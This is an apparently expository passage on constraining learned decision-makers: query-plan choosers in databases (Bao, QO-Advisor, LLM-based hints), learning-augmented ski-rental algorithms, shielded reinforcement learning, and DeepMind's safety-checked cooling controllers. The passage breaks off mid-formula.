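Generated kernels are hard to check partly because a model can write them in any way. Databases avoid most of this difficulty by building programs from a few kinds of operation with known effects, such as scanning a table or joining two tables on a shared column. A user describes the rows they want in a query language, usually SQL, and the database assembles a program, called a query plan, to find them.

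*Planner/Optimizer*, a manual page for the widely used open-source database PostgreSQL, describes three ways to join tables. A nested loop join reads the second table once for every row of the first. A hash join loads the second table into a structure built for fast lookups, then looks up each row of the first. A merge join sorts both tables and reads them in parallel. All three produce the same set of results, and the database's query optimiser picks the plan it estimates to be fastest.

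The estimates can be badly wrong. Suppose a shop has a million customers and a million orders, and someone asks for all orders from customers who live in Norway and have their language set to Norwegian. One customer in a thousand meets each condition. An optimiser that treats the conditions as independent multiplies the two shares and expects one matching customer. But the same 1,000 people meet both conditions. For one customer, a nested loop reads a million orders, which is slightly less work than a hash join, so the optimiser picks it. For 1,000 customers, the nested loop reads a billion rows, while a hash join would need about a million steps. The user gets the right orders but waits roughly a thousand times longer than necessary. *Query Optimization in the Wild* (Tian, 2025), a review of commercial systems by a Microsoft researcher, lists independence among the outdated assumptions behind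 cost estimates and cites a study in which every database tested routinely made large errors.

The guarantee φ is that the database returns the rows the query asks for. As with sorting, φ leaves some details open. Different plans may return the rows in different orders if the query doesn't specify an order, and may return different rows if the query asks for any ten that match.

### Bao and its hint sets

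In *Bao* (Marcus, Negi and colleagues, 2020), the chooser sits on top of an existing optimiser and influences it only through hints, which are switches such as "disable loop joins". A combination of hints is a hint set, and most of the experiments used 48 of them, each allowing some of the three join methods and some of three ways to scan a table. For each query, Bao works as follows:

1. The database's own optimiser produces one plan for each hint set.
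2. A neural network predicts how long each plan will take.
3. Bao picks a plan, and the database runs it.
4. Bao records the plan and its running time, and periodically retrains the network on these records.

Marcus and colleagues assume that every valid hint set leads to a plan with the correct result, and that the valid hint sets are known in advance. A hint set that disables all three join methods, for example, is invalid because the database would have no way to join tables. Under these assumptions, the network's choice affects only the running time, not the result.

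The choice of plan can greatly affect running time. Disabling loop joins made one query in a standard benchmark three times faster and another almost 50 times slower. Disabling them for every query was the best single hint set, but it did significantly worse than PostgreSQL's ordinary optimiser. Any gain therefore has to come from choosing separately for each query.

The network takes a plan as a tree of operations. Each operation is represented by a short list of numbers giving its type, its estimated cost and number of rows, and sometimes how much of the table is already in memory. Small tree-shaped filters slide over the plan and respond to patterns, such as a merge join directly above a hash join, which may cause an unnecessary sort. The numbers don't include table or column names, so the network can still be used when someone reorganises the database.

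Bao observes only the running time of the plan it picked, never those of the alternatives. Problems of this kind are called contextual bandits, after a gambler who faces several slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", and has some information about each before pulling an arm. Here each hint set is an arm and the plans are the information. With P for running time, the regret for a query is

R = (P(chosen plan) − minᵢ P(planᵢ))²

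and Bao tries to keep it low over many queries. Always picking the plan with the lowest forecast would not achieve this. If the network wrongly forecast that hash joins were slow, Bao would never run one and never discover the mistake.

Bao uses Thompson sampling, which puts randomness into the model's training. After every 100 queries, it draws a random sample from its latest 2,000 records, with some records appearing several times and others not at all, and trains the network on that sample. Each new network makes much the same forecasts for familiar kinds of plan, but the forecasts for unfamiliar kinds vary, so Bao occasionally tries them.

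Most of the benefit came from the slowest queries. On one type of cloud machine, 99% of queries finished within 130 seconds with PostgreSQL's optimiser and within 20 seconds with Bao. On a larger machine, a set of 5,000 queries took just over three hours instead of more than six, and the cost fell from $4.60 to $2.20, including the graphics processor used for training. The saving against a commercial database was only about 20%. In a separate test on 113 queries that were not in the training data, Bao made three slower, each by less than 3 seconds, and ten faster, each by more than 20 seconds. For each of the 113, some hint set beat PostgreSQL's own plan, so a perfect chooser would have slowed none of them.

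Planning with Bao took up to 210 milliseconds, compared with 140 for PostgreSQL. The difference matters little for a query that runs for minutes but could be unacceptable for one that normally finishes in a few milliseconds. Bao also has to try out plans, some of which may be slow. When the researchers added a hint set whose plans were 100 times slower than the best ones, Bao picked it only once in two hours, but in a working database a user would have had to wait for that query.

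A larger option set can eventually give better results. Neo, an earlier system from some of Bao's researchers, builds whole plans with a neural network and can use any logically correct plan. On a stable mix of queries, it overtook PostgreSQL after 24 hours and Bao after 65 hours. On a changing mix, it had not overtaken Bao by the end of the 72-hour experiment.

### Plans that return the wrong rows

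Hint sets do not always give correct plans. Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Logic Bugs of Join Optimizations in DBMS*, used hints to force four databases to run the same queries with different plans. They made the test data by splitting one large table into smaller ones, so they could read the correct result of each join from the original table. They found 115 bugs in 24 hours.

One such bug was in a version of MySQL, another widely used database. Its hash join treated 0 and −0 as different numbers, so a query that returned the right rows with a nested loop returned no rows and no error message with a hash join. A chooser trained on running time could learn to select such plans, because wrongly discarding rows early leaves less work for later steps.

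*Detecting DBMS Bugs with Context-Sensitive Instantiation and Multi-Plan Execution* (2023) uses differential testing, as compiler developers do, comparing the results of every plan the optimiser finds for a query.

### Microsoft's QO-Advisor

Bao learns from the queries it serves, so its experiments can slow users' queries. Microsoft wanted to avoid this when it adapted the idea for SCOPE, an internal system that processes petabytes of data a day on hundreds of thousands of machines. *Deploying a Steered Query Optimizer in Production at Microsoft* (Zhang, Interlandi and colleagues, 2022) describes the result, QO-Advisor. QO-Advisor experiments in advance, which is possible because more than 60% of SCOPE's jobs recur with the same operations on new data.

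SCOPE's optimiser has 256 rules for building plans. Some must stay on for a plan to be valid, and others are off by default because they are experimental or depend heavily on accurate estimates. An earlier version of the project tried 1,000 random combinations of rules for each job and ran the ten most promising. This took a lot of computation, and when a job became slower, engineers could hardly tell why.

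QO-Advisor changes at most one rule per job. It first finds the rules that can affect the job's plan, about ten on average. Ten rules that can each be on or off have 1,024 possible settings, but changing at most one rule leaves only 11 options. Choosing among fewer options takes less training data, and an engineer who sees a regression knows which rule to switch back. However, QO-Advisor misses improvements that require changing two rules together.

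Each proposed change then goes through several stages:

- A contextual bandit recommends a change. Its reward is the reduction in the optimiser's estimated cost, since running every candidate would be too expensive.
- SCOPE recompiles the job with the change. QO-Advisor drops the change if compilation fails or the estimated cost doesn't fall. In one day's test, 34.5% of the bandit's recommendations lowered the estimate, compared with 10.6% of random changes.
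- A test run outside production compares the changed job with the original. There is a limited budget for these runs, so QO-Advisor tests one job from each group of similar jobs.
- A validation model uses the amounts of data read and written in the test run to predict the change in machine time, meaning processor and input/output time added up over all machines. The change goes into production only if the predicted saving is at least 10%.

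The later stages are necessary because estimated costs predict performance poorly. Over 40% of jobs with large improvements in estimated cost ran slower. But the estimates still help to exclude terrible plans. When the researchers stopped using them and changed rules at random, some plans were so slow that the test runs, which normally take half a day, had not finished after three days.

A single test run isn't reliable either. When the team ran the same jobs ten times with identical settings, running times varied by over 5% for more than 90% of the jobs. QO-Advisor therefore uses a validation model and requires a 10% margin. In a test on 150 jobs, 91% of those that passed this threshold used less machine time.

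For 70 jobs that received recommendations on one day, machine time fell by 14.3% in total and running time by 8.9%. The largest increase in machine time for any job was 15%, compared with 100% for the earlier random method. Running time, which the validation model does not predict, increased for about a fifth of the jobs, by up to 45%. Microsoft has had the system on by default for some workloads since November 2021.

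The stages that Zhang and colleagues describe test whether a job compiles and how many computing resources it uses. They rely on SCOPE's rules, including the experimental ones, for correct results. The options are therefore safe by construction with respect to φ, but their resource use is only predicted to be acceptable, and about one accepted change in eleven failed to save machine time. At this scale, regressions in even 1% of jobs could produce more complaints than the product team could handle.

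### Language models as choosers

*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of LLMs for Query Optimization* (Akioyamen, Yi and Marcus, 2024) describes a much simpler chooser. A language model turns the text of a query into an embedding, and a small classifier uses it to choose between PostgreSQL's default plan and the plan from one alternative hint set. The classifier receives no information about the plans or the data, but it still reduced total running time on 3,246 benchmark queries by 72% compared with the default.

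Only 52% of the queries for which the classifier picked the alternative ran faster with it. Together with the other reported rates, this implies that about a quarter of all queries ran slower than with the default. Total running time still fell because the gains on slow queries were much larger than these losses. A company that pays for computing time might accept that, but a user whose query slowed down might not. The method also failed to scale to all 48 hint sets, the benchmark may have been in the language model's training data, and the measured times exclude the time needed to compute embeddings.

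Other systems use language models at different steps. *Training-Free Query Optimization via LLM-Based Plan Similarity* (2025) uses embeddings of plans to find similar past ones and reuses their hint sets. In *SEFRQO* (2025), a language model writes the hints itself, including the order of table joins. This makes many more plans possible, but PostgreSQL still builds the plan from the hints. *QUITE* (2025) has agents rewrite the query before adding hints. A rewritten query may return different rows from the original, so this step needs an equivalence check like those for generated kernels.

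According to Tian, language models remain experimental inside query optimisers because planning has to be fast, repeatable and absolutely correct. Correctness is less of an obstacle when the model only supplies hints. Speed is harder to achieve, since PostgreSQL took at most 140 milliseconds to plan a query in the Bao experiments.

### From correct plans to acceptable ones

Nearly every set of correct plans includes some that are unacceptably slow. In *HERO*, Zinchenko and Iazov (2024) ran benchmark queries with every combination of hints and found that a bad combination could severely slow virtually any query. These slowdowns can be hard to predict. Two queries had the same default plan, but the same hints cut one query's time from 14.5 to 9 seconds and made the other exceed the time limit.

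Engineers can remove plans that are reliably bad. SCOPE's developers, for example, prohibited cross products, which pair every row of one table with every row of another. This prevents many runaway jobs, but it also excludes the occasional query that needs one.

Another approach is to keep the default unless there is good evidence for a change. Zinchenko and Iazov's system makes a recommendation only if it has already seen a query with a similar default plan and similar statistics. *Probe-Based Routing for Join Optimizer Selection* (Burlakov, Rybakina and colleagues, 2026) applies the same principle to choosing the algorithm that orders joins. PostgreSQL normally picks this algorithm by the number of tables alone, using a near-exhaustive search for fewer than 12 and a genetic search for 12 or more. But the faster search can differ between queries that join the same number of tables. One 14-table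 query took 18.1 seconds with the genetic search and 10.2 with the near-exhaustive one, while another took 0.99 and 1.34 seconds respectively.

Burlakov and colleagues' router groups similar queries and departs from PostgreSQL's rule only for groups in which one algorithm clearly performed best on a wide enough variety of past queries. In replays of recorded times, the router cut the average time by 12.3% on one benchmark and 8.5% on another. On a third, of 29 deliberately difficult queries, it stayed within 3% of the default. They note that the router runs only one algorithm, so a wrong choice means waiting for that algorithm's full running time.

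Commercial databases also check for regressions after queries run. Tian reports that Microsoft's SQL Server keeps a history of each query's plans and can return to the last good one when a new plan is slower. Oracle's database keeps a set of approved plans for each query and usually picks the one with the lowest estimated cost. Google's BigQuery uses records of earlier runs to improve later plans. These products adjust an existing optimiser instead of replacing it. *Low Rank Learning for Offline Query Optimization* (2025) says hint-based systems have been adopted because their results vary less than those of fully learned optimisers. *RELOAD* (2026) still lists regressions on individual queries as an obstacle to commercial use.

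Returning to an old plan limits how often a bad choice recurs, but the first bad run may still take hours. To limit that delay, the database can run the default plan alongside the learned choice and keep whichever result comes first. This protects against wrong forecasts, which SATzilla's backup solver does not, but it takes more computation than keeping -Oz as a compiler's second option.

Let D be the default plan's running time and C the chosen plan's. If each plan has its own processor, the user waits for the smaller of D and C, and the two processors together do twice that much work. Since the smaller of the two is never more than D, the work never exceeds 2D. Suppose two queries each take 30 seconds by default, and the learned choice makes one three times faster and the other 50 times slower, as disabling loop joins did:

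| Method | Wait, query 1 (seconds) | Wait, query 2 (seconds) | Total wait | Total work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default only | 30 | 30 | 60 | 60 |
| Learned choice only | 10 | 1,500 | 1,510 | 1,510 |
| Both, keeping the first to finish | 10 | 30 | 40 | 80 |

Running the default and learned plans in parallel reduces the wait by a third compared with running the default alone, but takes a third more work. It saves work only on queries where the learned plan is more than twice as fast as the default. On a single processor, the plans have to take turns, so the wait can double as well as the work.

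*ROME* (Wei and Trummer, 2024) describes a system that runs several plans for the same query at once. It picks plans with different intermediate results, so that one wrong estimate is unlikely to slow them all. Wei and Trummer argue that the duplicated work is worthwhile because a few very bad plans often account for most of a database's running time. The system is meant for a single user analysing data. When many people use a database at once, the processors running extra plans may be better used for other queries.

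The limit of 2D is only approximate, because plans that run together compete for memory and disk access. It also holds only if the default plan is one of those running. A query that changes data, such as one that subtracts money from an account, must not take effect twice. If a faulty plan quickly returns an empty result, the database will stop the correct plan and give the user that result.

### Algorithms with predictions

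A branch of computer science studies how far an algorithm can benefit from predictions while limiting the damage from wrong ones. *Improving Online Algorithms via ML Predictions* (Kumar, Purohit and Svitkina, 2024; first presented in 2018) uses the ski-rental problem. A skier can rent skis for 1 a day or buy them for b, but doesn't know x, the number of days the season will last. With hindsight, the lowest cost is the smaller of b and x. A skier who rents for b − 1 days and buys on day b never pays more than twice this minimum, and no fixed rule without predictions can guarantee better.

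Suppose a model predicts a season of y days. A skier who simply trusts it buys at once if y is at least b and otherwise rents throughout. This is ideal when the prediction is right. But if skis cost 100 and the model predicts 50 days for a season that lasts 1,000, the skier pays 1,000 instead of 100, and the ratio grows without limit as the season gets longer.

Two numbers describe how good such a rule is. Its consistency is the worst ratio between its cost and the best possible cost when the prediction is perfect. Its robustness, as in the sorting example, is the worst ratio for any prediction at all. Kumar and colleagues let the skier set a number λ between 0 and 1, where a smaller λ means more trust in the model:

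- If y ≥ b, buy at the start of day λb.
- If y < b, buy at the start of day b/λ.

The rule rounds both days up. Its consistency is at most 1 + λ and its robustness at most 1 + 1/λ. With b = 100 and λ = 0.5, these limits are 1.5 and 3. If the model predicts a long season, the skier rents for 49 days and then buys, for a total of 149. If the prediction is right, the lowest possible cost is 100, so the ratio is 1.49. If the season ends on day 50, renting throughout would have cost 50, so the ratio is 2.98. If the model wrongly predicts a short season, the skier rents for 199 days before buying and pays 299 instead of 100.

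Setting λ to 0.1 improves the consistency to 1.1 but worsens the robustness to 11. At λ = 1 the rule ignores the prediction and both limits are 2. Choosing the purchase day at random gives a better trade-off on average, with limits of about 1.27 and 2.61 for λ = 0.5 and b = 100. The proofs do not depend on the model or the size of its errors, so they hold for every chooser.

Deciding when to give up on a slow query plan is the same rent-or-buy problem. Running the learned plan for a second is like renting for a day, and starting the default plan, which takes b seconds, is like buying. If the default plan takes 100 seconds, λ is 0.5 and the model predicts that the learned plan will be faster, the database runs the learned plan for up to about 200 seconds before switching to the default, so the user waits at most about 300 seconds.

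Three times the default's running time may still be too long. An owner can set a tighter limit by stopping the learned plan after a quarter of the default's time and switching to the default, so that no query takes more than 1.25 times as long as before. But the database then loses every speedup of less than a factor of four. In the table's example, it would stop both learned plans after 7.5 seconds, and both users would wait 37.5 seconds, although one of the plans would have finished in 10.

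Setting these time limits also requires a figure for how long the default plan takes. For a recurring job, the database can look this up in its records. For a new query, it has only the optimiser's estimate, which may be wrong by a factor of a thousand. Running both plans side by side requires no estimate.

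## Shielded reinforcement learning, which computes the safe options at every step

A database can stop a slow query plan and start another because the first plan has changed nothing, but machines that act in the physical world often can't start again. If a car is heading for a cliff too fast to stop, all the driver's remaining options are bad. An action by such a machine is therefore safe only if it leaves the machine with safe actions to take next.

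In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent tries actions, receives a number called a reward after each one, and learns which actions bring the most reward. Engineers can subtract reward for harmful actions, but the agent has to do some harm before it learns to avoid it, and it may still do harm after training. A shield blocks dangerous actions during training and in use. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) adapted shields from earlier work on control software and explained how to compute them for learning agents.

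### Which states can stay safe

Suppose a tank holds a whole number of units of water. At each step, an agent decides whether a pump adds 0 or 3 units, and customers then remove 0, 1 or 2. The level must stay between 1 and 9. Leaving the pump off is safe only if the level is at least 3, because customers may take 2 units. Running it is safe only if the level is at most 6, because they may take none.

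| Level | Pump off | Pump on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | Could fall below 1 | Safe |
| 3 to 6 | Safe | Safe |
| 7 to 9 | Safe | Could rise above 9 |

Every level has at least one safe action, so the agent can keep the tank within its limits forever. It has a choice only at levels 3 to 6, where it could learn, for instance, to pump when electricity is cheap.

If the tank is smaller, with limits of 1 to 4, neither action is safe at level 2, because running the pump could raise the level to 5 and leaving it off could lower it to 0. Levels 1, 3 and 4 each have an action that can't break the limits in the next step, but all three of those actions can lead to level 2, so no starting level guarantees that the tank will stay within its limits. A shield that checked only one step ahead would still permit those actions and could then be left with no safe option. With limits of 1 to 5, every level has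 exactly one safe action, so the tank can stay safe forever but the agent has nothing to decide.

The general procedure for finding the states that can stay safe is:

1. Let W be the set of all states that don't themselves break the rule.
2. Remove from W every state in which each available action could lead outside W.
3. Repeat step 2 until nothing changes.

For the small tank, the first round removes level 2 and the second removes levels 1, 3 and 4. The option set in a state s is then

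A(s) = {a : every state that action a can lead to from s is in W}.

Game theorists call the final W the winning region. A(s) is never empty there, and a system that starts in W never leaves it, whatever the agent picks from A(s). The calculation takes time proportional to the size of the model, according to *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025), a review by several of the method's developers. If the starting state is not in W, no shield can guarantee that the system follows the rule, and engineers have to relax the rule or change the system.

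### From a written rule to a shield

To build a shield, engineers supply a safety rule and a model of the environment. Alshiekh and colleagues also use a water tank as an example, one that holds 100 litres of hot water. The agent has to learn to save energy without knowing how the water level affects the heater's consumption. Under the safety rule, the tank must never overflow or run dry, and each setting of the inflow valve must last at least three seconds to limit wear.

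The researchers write these rules in linear temporal logic, which extends ordinary logic with operators for time. G means "at every step" and X means "at the next step". One part of the rule is G(level < 100). Another is

G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close)),

which requires the valve to stay closed for two more steps after it closes. The method covers only safety rules, meaning rules whose violation always becomes certain after a finite number of steps.

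The model describes how the level can change. The open valve adds 1 to 2 litres a second, and users draw off 0 to 1. The model leaves out everything that doesn't affect safety, such as energy consumption. It can be much simpler than the real tank, but it has to include everything the real tank might do.

Software then combines the rule and the model into a game between two players. The environment picks how the level changes, the system picks the valve setting, and the system wins if it never breaks the rule. The tank's game has 602 states. Solving it gives a shield that, among other things, prevents the valve from opening when the level is above 93 litres, a threshold nobody had to work out by hand. Once opened, the valve has to stay open for three seconds, which could add 6 litres, so opening it at 94 litres could bring the level to the limit of 100.

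If the real tank does something the model excludes, this counts as a win for the system in the game. The shield computed from the game then no longer blocks any action, so engineers who want protection in such cases have to add a fallback.

### Two ways to attach a shield

A preemptive shield, or pre-shield, gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from. A post-posed shield, or post-shield, lets the agent propose any action and replaces it if it is unsafe. Either way, only safe actions reach the environment. *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (2026) notes that both kinds of shield follow from the same calculation of permitted actions.

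Pre-shields are easy to use with learning algorithms that accept a list of forbidden actions, and several popular algorithms have versions that do. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes software that computes a shield and passes such a list to the agent at every training step. A post-shield also works with an agent that has finished training, and the agent needs no information about the shield.

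Alshiekh and colleagues consider two ways for an agent to learn from a post-shield's corrections during training. The rejected action can receive a penalty, or it can receive the reward that the replacement earned. With the second method, the agent may keep proposing unsafe actions because they never appear to cause harm. Penalties don't guarantee that it will stop either, so the shield has to stay in place after training.

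The agent can also rank several actions, and the shield then takes the first safe one. In a simulated grid where a robot had to avoid walls and another moving robot, the only agent to find the best route was one that ranked three actions and was not penalized when the shield corrected it. Shielded agents tended to learn faster in this grid and in a smaller one with bombs. Computing the shields took two seconds or less.

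Alshiekh and colleagues ran three other experiments. A simulated car learning to drive round a block never crashed with a shield, but was still crashing at the end of training without one. In the Atari game Seaquest, a shield made a submarine surface before its oxygen ran out, without changing the agent's score. In the hot-water tank, agents found the best policy with or without a shield, but sooner with one. These results come from simulations, and for the grids the researchers had exact models. Könighofer and colleagues warn that shields can also slow learning, partly because experience of unsafe states can help an agent understand its task.

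Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give evidence that testing an agent is no substitute for a shield. They trained more than 250 agents to steer around obstacles and picked the five best. None collided in 100 random trials, but a verification program found situations in which each would hit a wall. In another comparison, the agents' collision rates were 0.21% to 0.62% without a shield and zero with one.

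The shield changed only 5% to 11% of the actions, but checking every action multiplied the computation needed at run time by 31 to 40. Corsi and colleagues reduce this computation by proving in advance that the network acts safely on some regions of its input, then running the shield only outside those regions. Unlike an ordinary shield, this method requires a new proof whenever engineers retrain the network.

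### Staying safe without finishing

A single shield for a safety rule can permit every action that any safe shield would permit. Suppose that when the tank with limits of 1 to 9 is at level 4, one safe shield permits only pumping and another permits only leaving the pump off. A shield that permits both actions is also safe, because either action keeps the tank in the winning region. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) defines the most permissive shield as the one that allows the largest set of actions in each state.

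A requirement to reach a goal generally has no such largest set. Suppose a drone is one step from its destination and can either fly there or hover. It can hover once or a hundred times before flying there and still reach its destination. But a shield that permits every such delay has to permit hovering at every step, and the drone may then hover forever. A limit of five hovers would prevent this, but there is no largest limit that would, because a limit can always be raised by one to permit a longer delay.

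Bernet, Janin and Walukiewicz prove a general version of this result in *Permissive strategies*. A game has a largest winning strategy only if it is essentially a safety game, in which staying in the winning region is enough to win. An agent with an ordinary shield may therefore stay safe and never finish its task.

A deadline solves this problem by turning the goal into a safety rule. If the drone is two steps from its destination and has five steps left, the shield can let it hover three times and must then make it fly. This works only if flying always gets the drone there in the model. If the model includes wind that could hold the drone back forever, no state meets the deadline with certainty, so the winning region is empty.

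A weaker approach blocks only actions that make the goal impossible, such as draining the battery. Könighofer and colleagues say this can be enough if the agent keeps trying random actions, because it will then reach the goal eventually. But the guarantee no longer holds for every chooser. It depends on a fairness assumption like the one Dijkstra called a mistake, and it fails if engineers turn off random exploration after training.

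In *Follow the STARs* (Anand, Nayak and colleagues, 2025), the shield influences which action the agent chooses. The agent gives each action a probability, and the shield increases the probabilities of actions that make progress towards the goal. An operator can adjust how strongly it does this while the robot is running, for instance to send the robot to a charging station when its battery is low. Stronger enforcement brings the robot to its required destinations more often but can reduce the reward it earns elsewhere. The designer therefore has to decide how much of the choice to leave to the agent, which a pure safety rule doesn't require.

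### When some risk is unavoidable

A shield based on a worst-case model can exclude too many actions. For example, a shield that allows no risk will keep a drone away from buildings if a gust of wind could push it into one, even if such gusts are rare. Probabilistic shields permit a small risk. In the version that Könighofer and colleagues describe in their 2025 review, an action is safe if the agent could still keep the probability of an accident within the next h steps at or below ε. The limit on steps is necessary because an accident that is very unlikely at any one step becomes almost certain if the system runs long enough.

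One test of shielding used a simulated drone delivering a package, with a 5% chance at each step that the wind would displace it. A shield with ε = 0, which allowed no risk, made the drone fly around a building. With ε = 0.03 or 0.05, the drone could take a shorter route between buildings while keeping some distance from them. With these two settings, it learned faster and earned more reward than with the zero-risk shield or no shield.

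The weakness of this method is that small risks can add up to more than the owner's limit. Suppose a journey has four steps. At each step, action A is safe and action B causes an accident with probability 0.1, and the owner wants a total accident probability of at most 0.1. The shield permits B at the first step because the agent could choose A from then on. If no accident happens, it permits B at each later step for the same reason. An agent that always chooses B therefore has an accident with probability 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%.

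A shield can do better if it keeps track of the risks the agent has already taken, but Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) prove in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that in some environments no shield can both enforce a limit on total risk and permit every policy that meets the limit. Suppose a robot has an equal chance of entering either of two corridors, and its probability of an accident must not exceed 50%. Each corridor has a safe door and a door that always leads to an accident. A policy that uses the dangerous door in only one of the corridors meets the limit, but a policy that uses it in both always has an accident. When the robot is in the left corridor, the shield can't observe what the robot would have done in the right one. If the shield permits both dangerous doors, it fails to enforce the limit, and if it blocks either, it blocks a policy that meets the limit.

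Heck and colleagues therefore study several compromises. A pessimistic shield uses the worst-case assumption about what the agent would have done elsewhere. It guarantees the limit, but in experiments it permitted only the same actions as a traditional shield. An optimistic shield uses the best-case assumption and blocks only a few clearly dangerous actions, but it doesn't guarantee the limit. A third type permits selected risks, such as the dangerous door in the left corridor, and blocks the rest. It guarantees the limit and permits much more than the pessimistic shield, though selecting the risks well may require a large record of past behaviour. This shield can be updated from that record between runs, but updating it after every step would be unsafe, even though each updated version is safe on its own.

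*Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (le Court et al., 2025) adds information to the agent's description of the current state to give a strict guarantee on total risk during training and use. The method assumes that engineers know the probabilities that matter for safety.

All of these calculations are harder in large environments because the number of states grows exponentially with the number of features in the model, such as the positions of other robots. *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2020) avoids computing every state in advance. While a robot travels along a corridor, the software calculates the risks of the choices the robot will have at the next junction. It then blocks actions that are much riskier than the safest one available. The safest action is never blocked, so the robot always has at least one option, but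 in a bad situation even that action may be too dangerous to be acceptable.

### When the model may be wrong

A shield's guarantee is only as good as its model. If the pump in the tank adds 4 units instead of 3, a shield built for 3 will permit pumping at level 6 and the tank may overflow. Fulton and Platzer (2019), in *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning*, deal with this uncertainty by starting with several possible models, M. The agent may take only actions that are safe under all of them:

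A(s) = {a : a is safe in state s under every model in M}.

After each action, the system removes any model that the result contradicts. As M shrinks, the agent gains options. The system can also favour safe actions that help distinguish the remaining models.

Suppose the tank's limits are 1 to 9 and engineers don't know whether the pump adds 3 or 4 units. At first, the agent may pump only at level 5 or below. If pumping at level 3 brings the level to 4, the pump can't be adding 4 units, because the level would then be at least 5 even if customers took their maximum of 2. The system removes the 4-unit model and then permits pumping at level 6 too. If the level had risen to 5 or 6, both models would have remained.

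Fulton and Platzer prove that the system stays safe if the true model is in the original set of models and the agent always has an action that is safe under every remaining model. Their models are differential equations with machine-checked safety proofs. They tested the method on a simulated cruise control that had to keep its distance from the car in front while an unknown factor changed how strongly the car responded to commands. It had no crashes in 1,000 training episodes, compared with 204 for an earlier method.

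The proof doesn't apply if the true model is missing from M. If the pump actually adds 5 units, pumping at level 5 is still safe under both models, so the algorithm permits it and the tank may overflow. If later observations contradict both models and no models remain, every action counts as "safe under every model in M", so the published algorithm would permit anything. An engineer would have to add a fallback for this case, such as switching off the pump and calling an operator.

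Alshiekh and colleagues acknowledge that the main drawback of shielding is that it needs at least an approximate model of which actions are dangerous and when. They argue that this is unavoidable if the safe actions depend on the state of the environment, since without such a model there is no way to know which actions to permit. Könighofer and colleagues add that a shield can keep a system out of any state marked "collision" but can't ensure that a camera recognises an obstacle.

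Recent work tries to learn part of the model from data. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) uses samples to estimate a range for each unknown probability, then builds a shield that is safe for every value in those ranges. The result is safe only with high probability, because there is a small chance that a true value lies outside its estimated range. More samples give narrower ranges, so the agent can earn more reward. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) uses one batch of data to enlarge the set of states it treats as safe and a separate batch to certify the result, because testing an estimate on the data that produced it can make it look better than it is.

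*ProSh* (2025) uses a learned estimate of risk, called a critic, to decide which actions the shield permits. Its safety guarantee depends on the critic's error shrinking to zero. Until then, the permitted actions are only predicted to be safe, as in cooling plants where a neural network forecasts whether a setting will meet the constraints.

*Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Corsi and colleagues, 2025) extends shields from systems with a limited number of states and actions to more realistic machines, such as robots, whose positions and movements can take any value.

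Mistakes in a shield can be hard to find by inspection, even when the method that produced it is mathematically sound. Rieder, Pranger and colleagues (2025) note in *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* that people often find an automatically computed shield's decisions as hard to interpret as the learned agent's. To make the shield's behaviour easier to understand, they use decision trees, which lay out a decision as a series of simple questions.

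## Cooling plants that screen options with a learned prediction

A shield requires a model that covers everything the environment might do. Engineers can build a physical model of a large building's cooling system, but each building takes a lot of work, and equipment, weather and demand keep changing. Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind instead trained neural networks on records of how cooling plants had behaved. The networks forecast what each combination of settings would do, and the controller rejects combinations with bad forecasts. The remaining options are only predicted to be safe, so the guarantee is weaker than a shield's.

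### Google's data-centre controller

In 2016 Google reported that DeepMind's machine learning had cut the energy used to cool its data centres by up to 40%. That system only made recommendations, which the operators carried out. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes a successor that controlled the cooling directly.

Every five minutes, the controller collected readings from thousands of sensors. Neural networks in the cloud predicted how different combinations of actions would affect energy use and temperature. The controller dropped low-confidence actions, checked the actions it selected against the operators' limits, and sent them to the data centre. The local control system then checked them against its own limits before carrying them out. If the controller broke a limit, the system switched automatically to a neutral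 state. Operators could also return to the plant's ordinary rules at any time.

Energy use per unit of cooling was 12% below its historical level when the controller started and about 30% below it nine months later. A comparison with the past can't fully separate the controller's effect from other changes at the sites. Gamble and Gao say they kept the controller within a narrow range of settings, giving up some savings for safety. A more recent controller, trained on recorded data, saved 14% to 21% in a working data centre, according to *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026). Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) warns that such figures are not always comparable and may be a poor guide to what another site could save.

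It is unclear whether Google still uses the 2018 controller. Data Centre Magazine (2026) describes Google's system in the present tense but repeats the savings reported in 2016. Neither Google's current data centre page, *Driving sustainable innovation for society*, nor the highlights of its *2026 Environmental Report* (2026) mention the controller. According to the data centre page, cooling and other overheads used 9% as much energy as the computing equipment in 2025. A further 30% cut in all overheads would therefore reduce total energy use by only about 2.5%.

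### How BCOOLER picks its settings

DeepMind and Google published much more detail about BCOOLER, a controller for commercial buildings with a similar core algorithm. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes tests at a university and at a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. Both sites have a chiller plant, which cools water that circulates through the buildings. A rule-based controller from Trane, a building-management company, normally runs the plant. For example, it sets the water temperature and the number of pumps running.

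BCOOLER made these decisions every five minutes. An action consisted of 12 settings, and the controller chose one as follows:

1. Software generated up to 100,000 combinations of settings that met all 59 limits on the settings themselves.
2. Ten neural networks predicted each combination's energy use over the next 15 minutes. They also predicted how high or low 24 quantities with limits, such as water temperatures, would go.
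3. The controller rejected every combination for which the forecast of any of the 24 quantities came too close to its limit.
4. It picked the remaining combination with the lowest predicted energy use, after adding a penalty for uncertainty. In 5% of decisions, it instead tried a promising combination that it was less sure about, to gather data.

For a quantity with an upper limit u, a combination passed step 3 if

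μ + ασ ≤ u,

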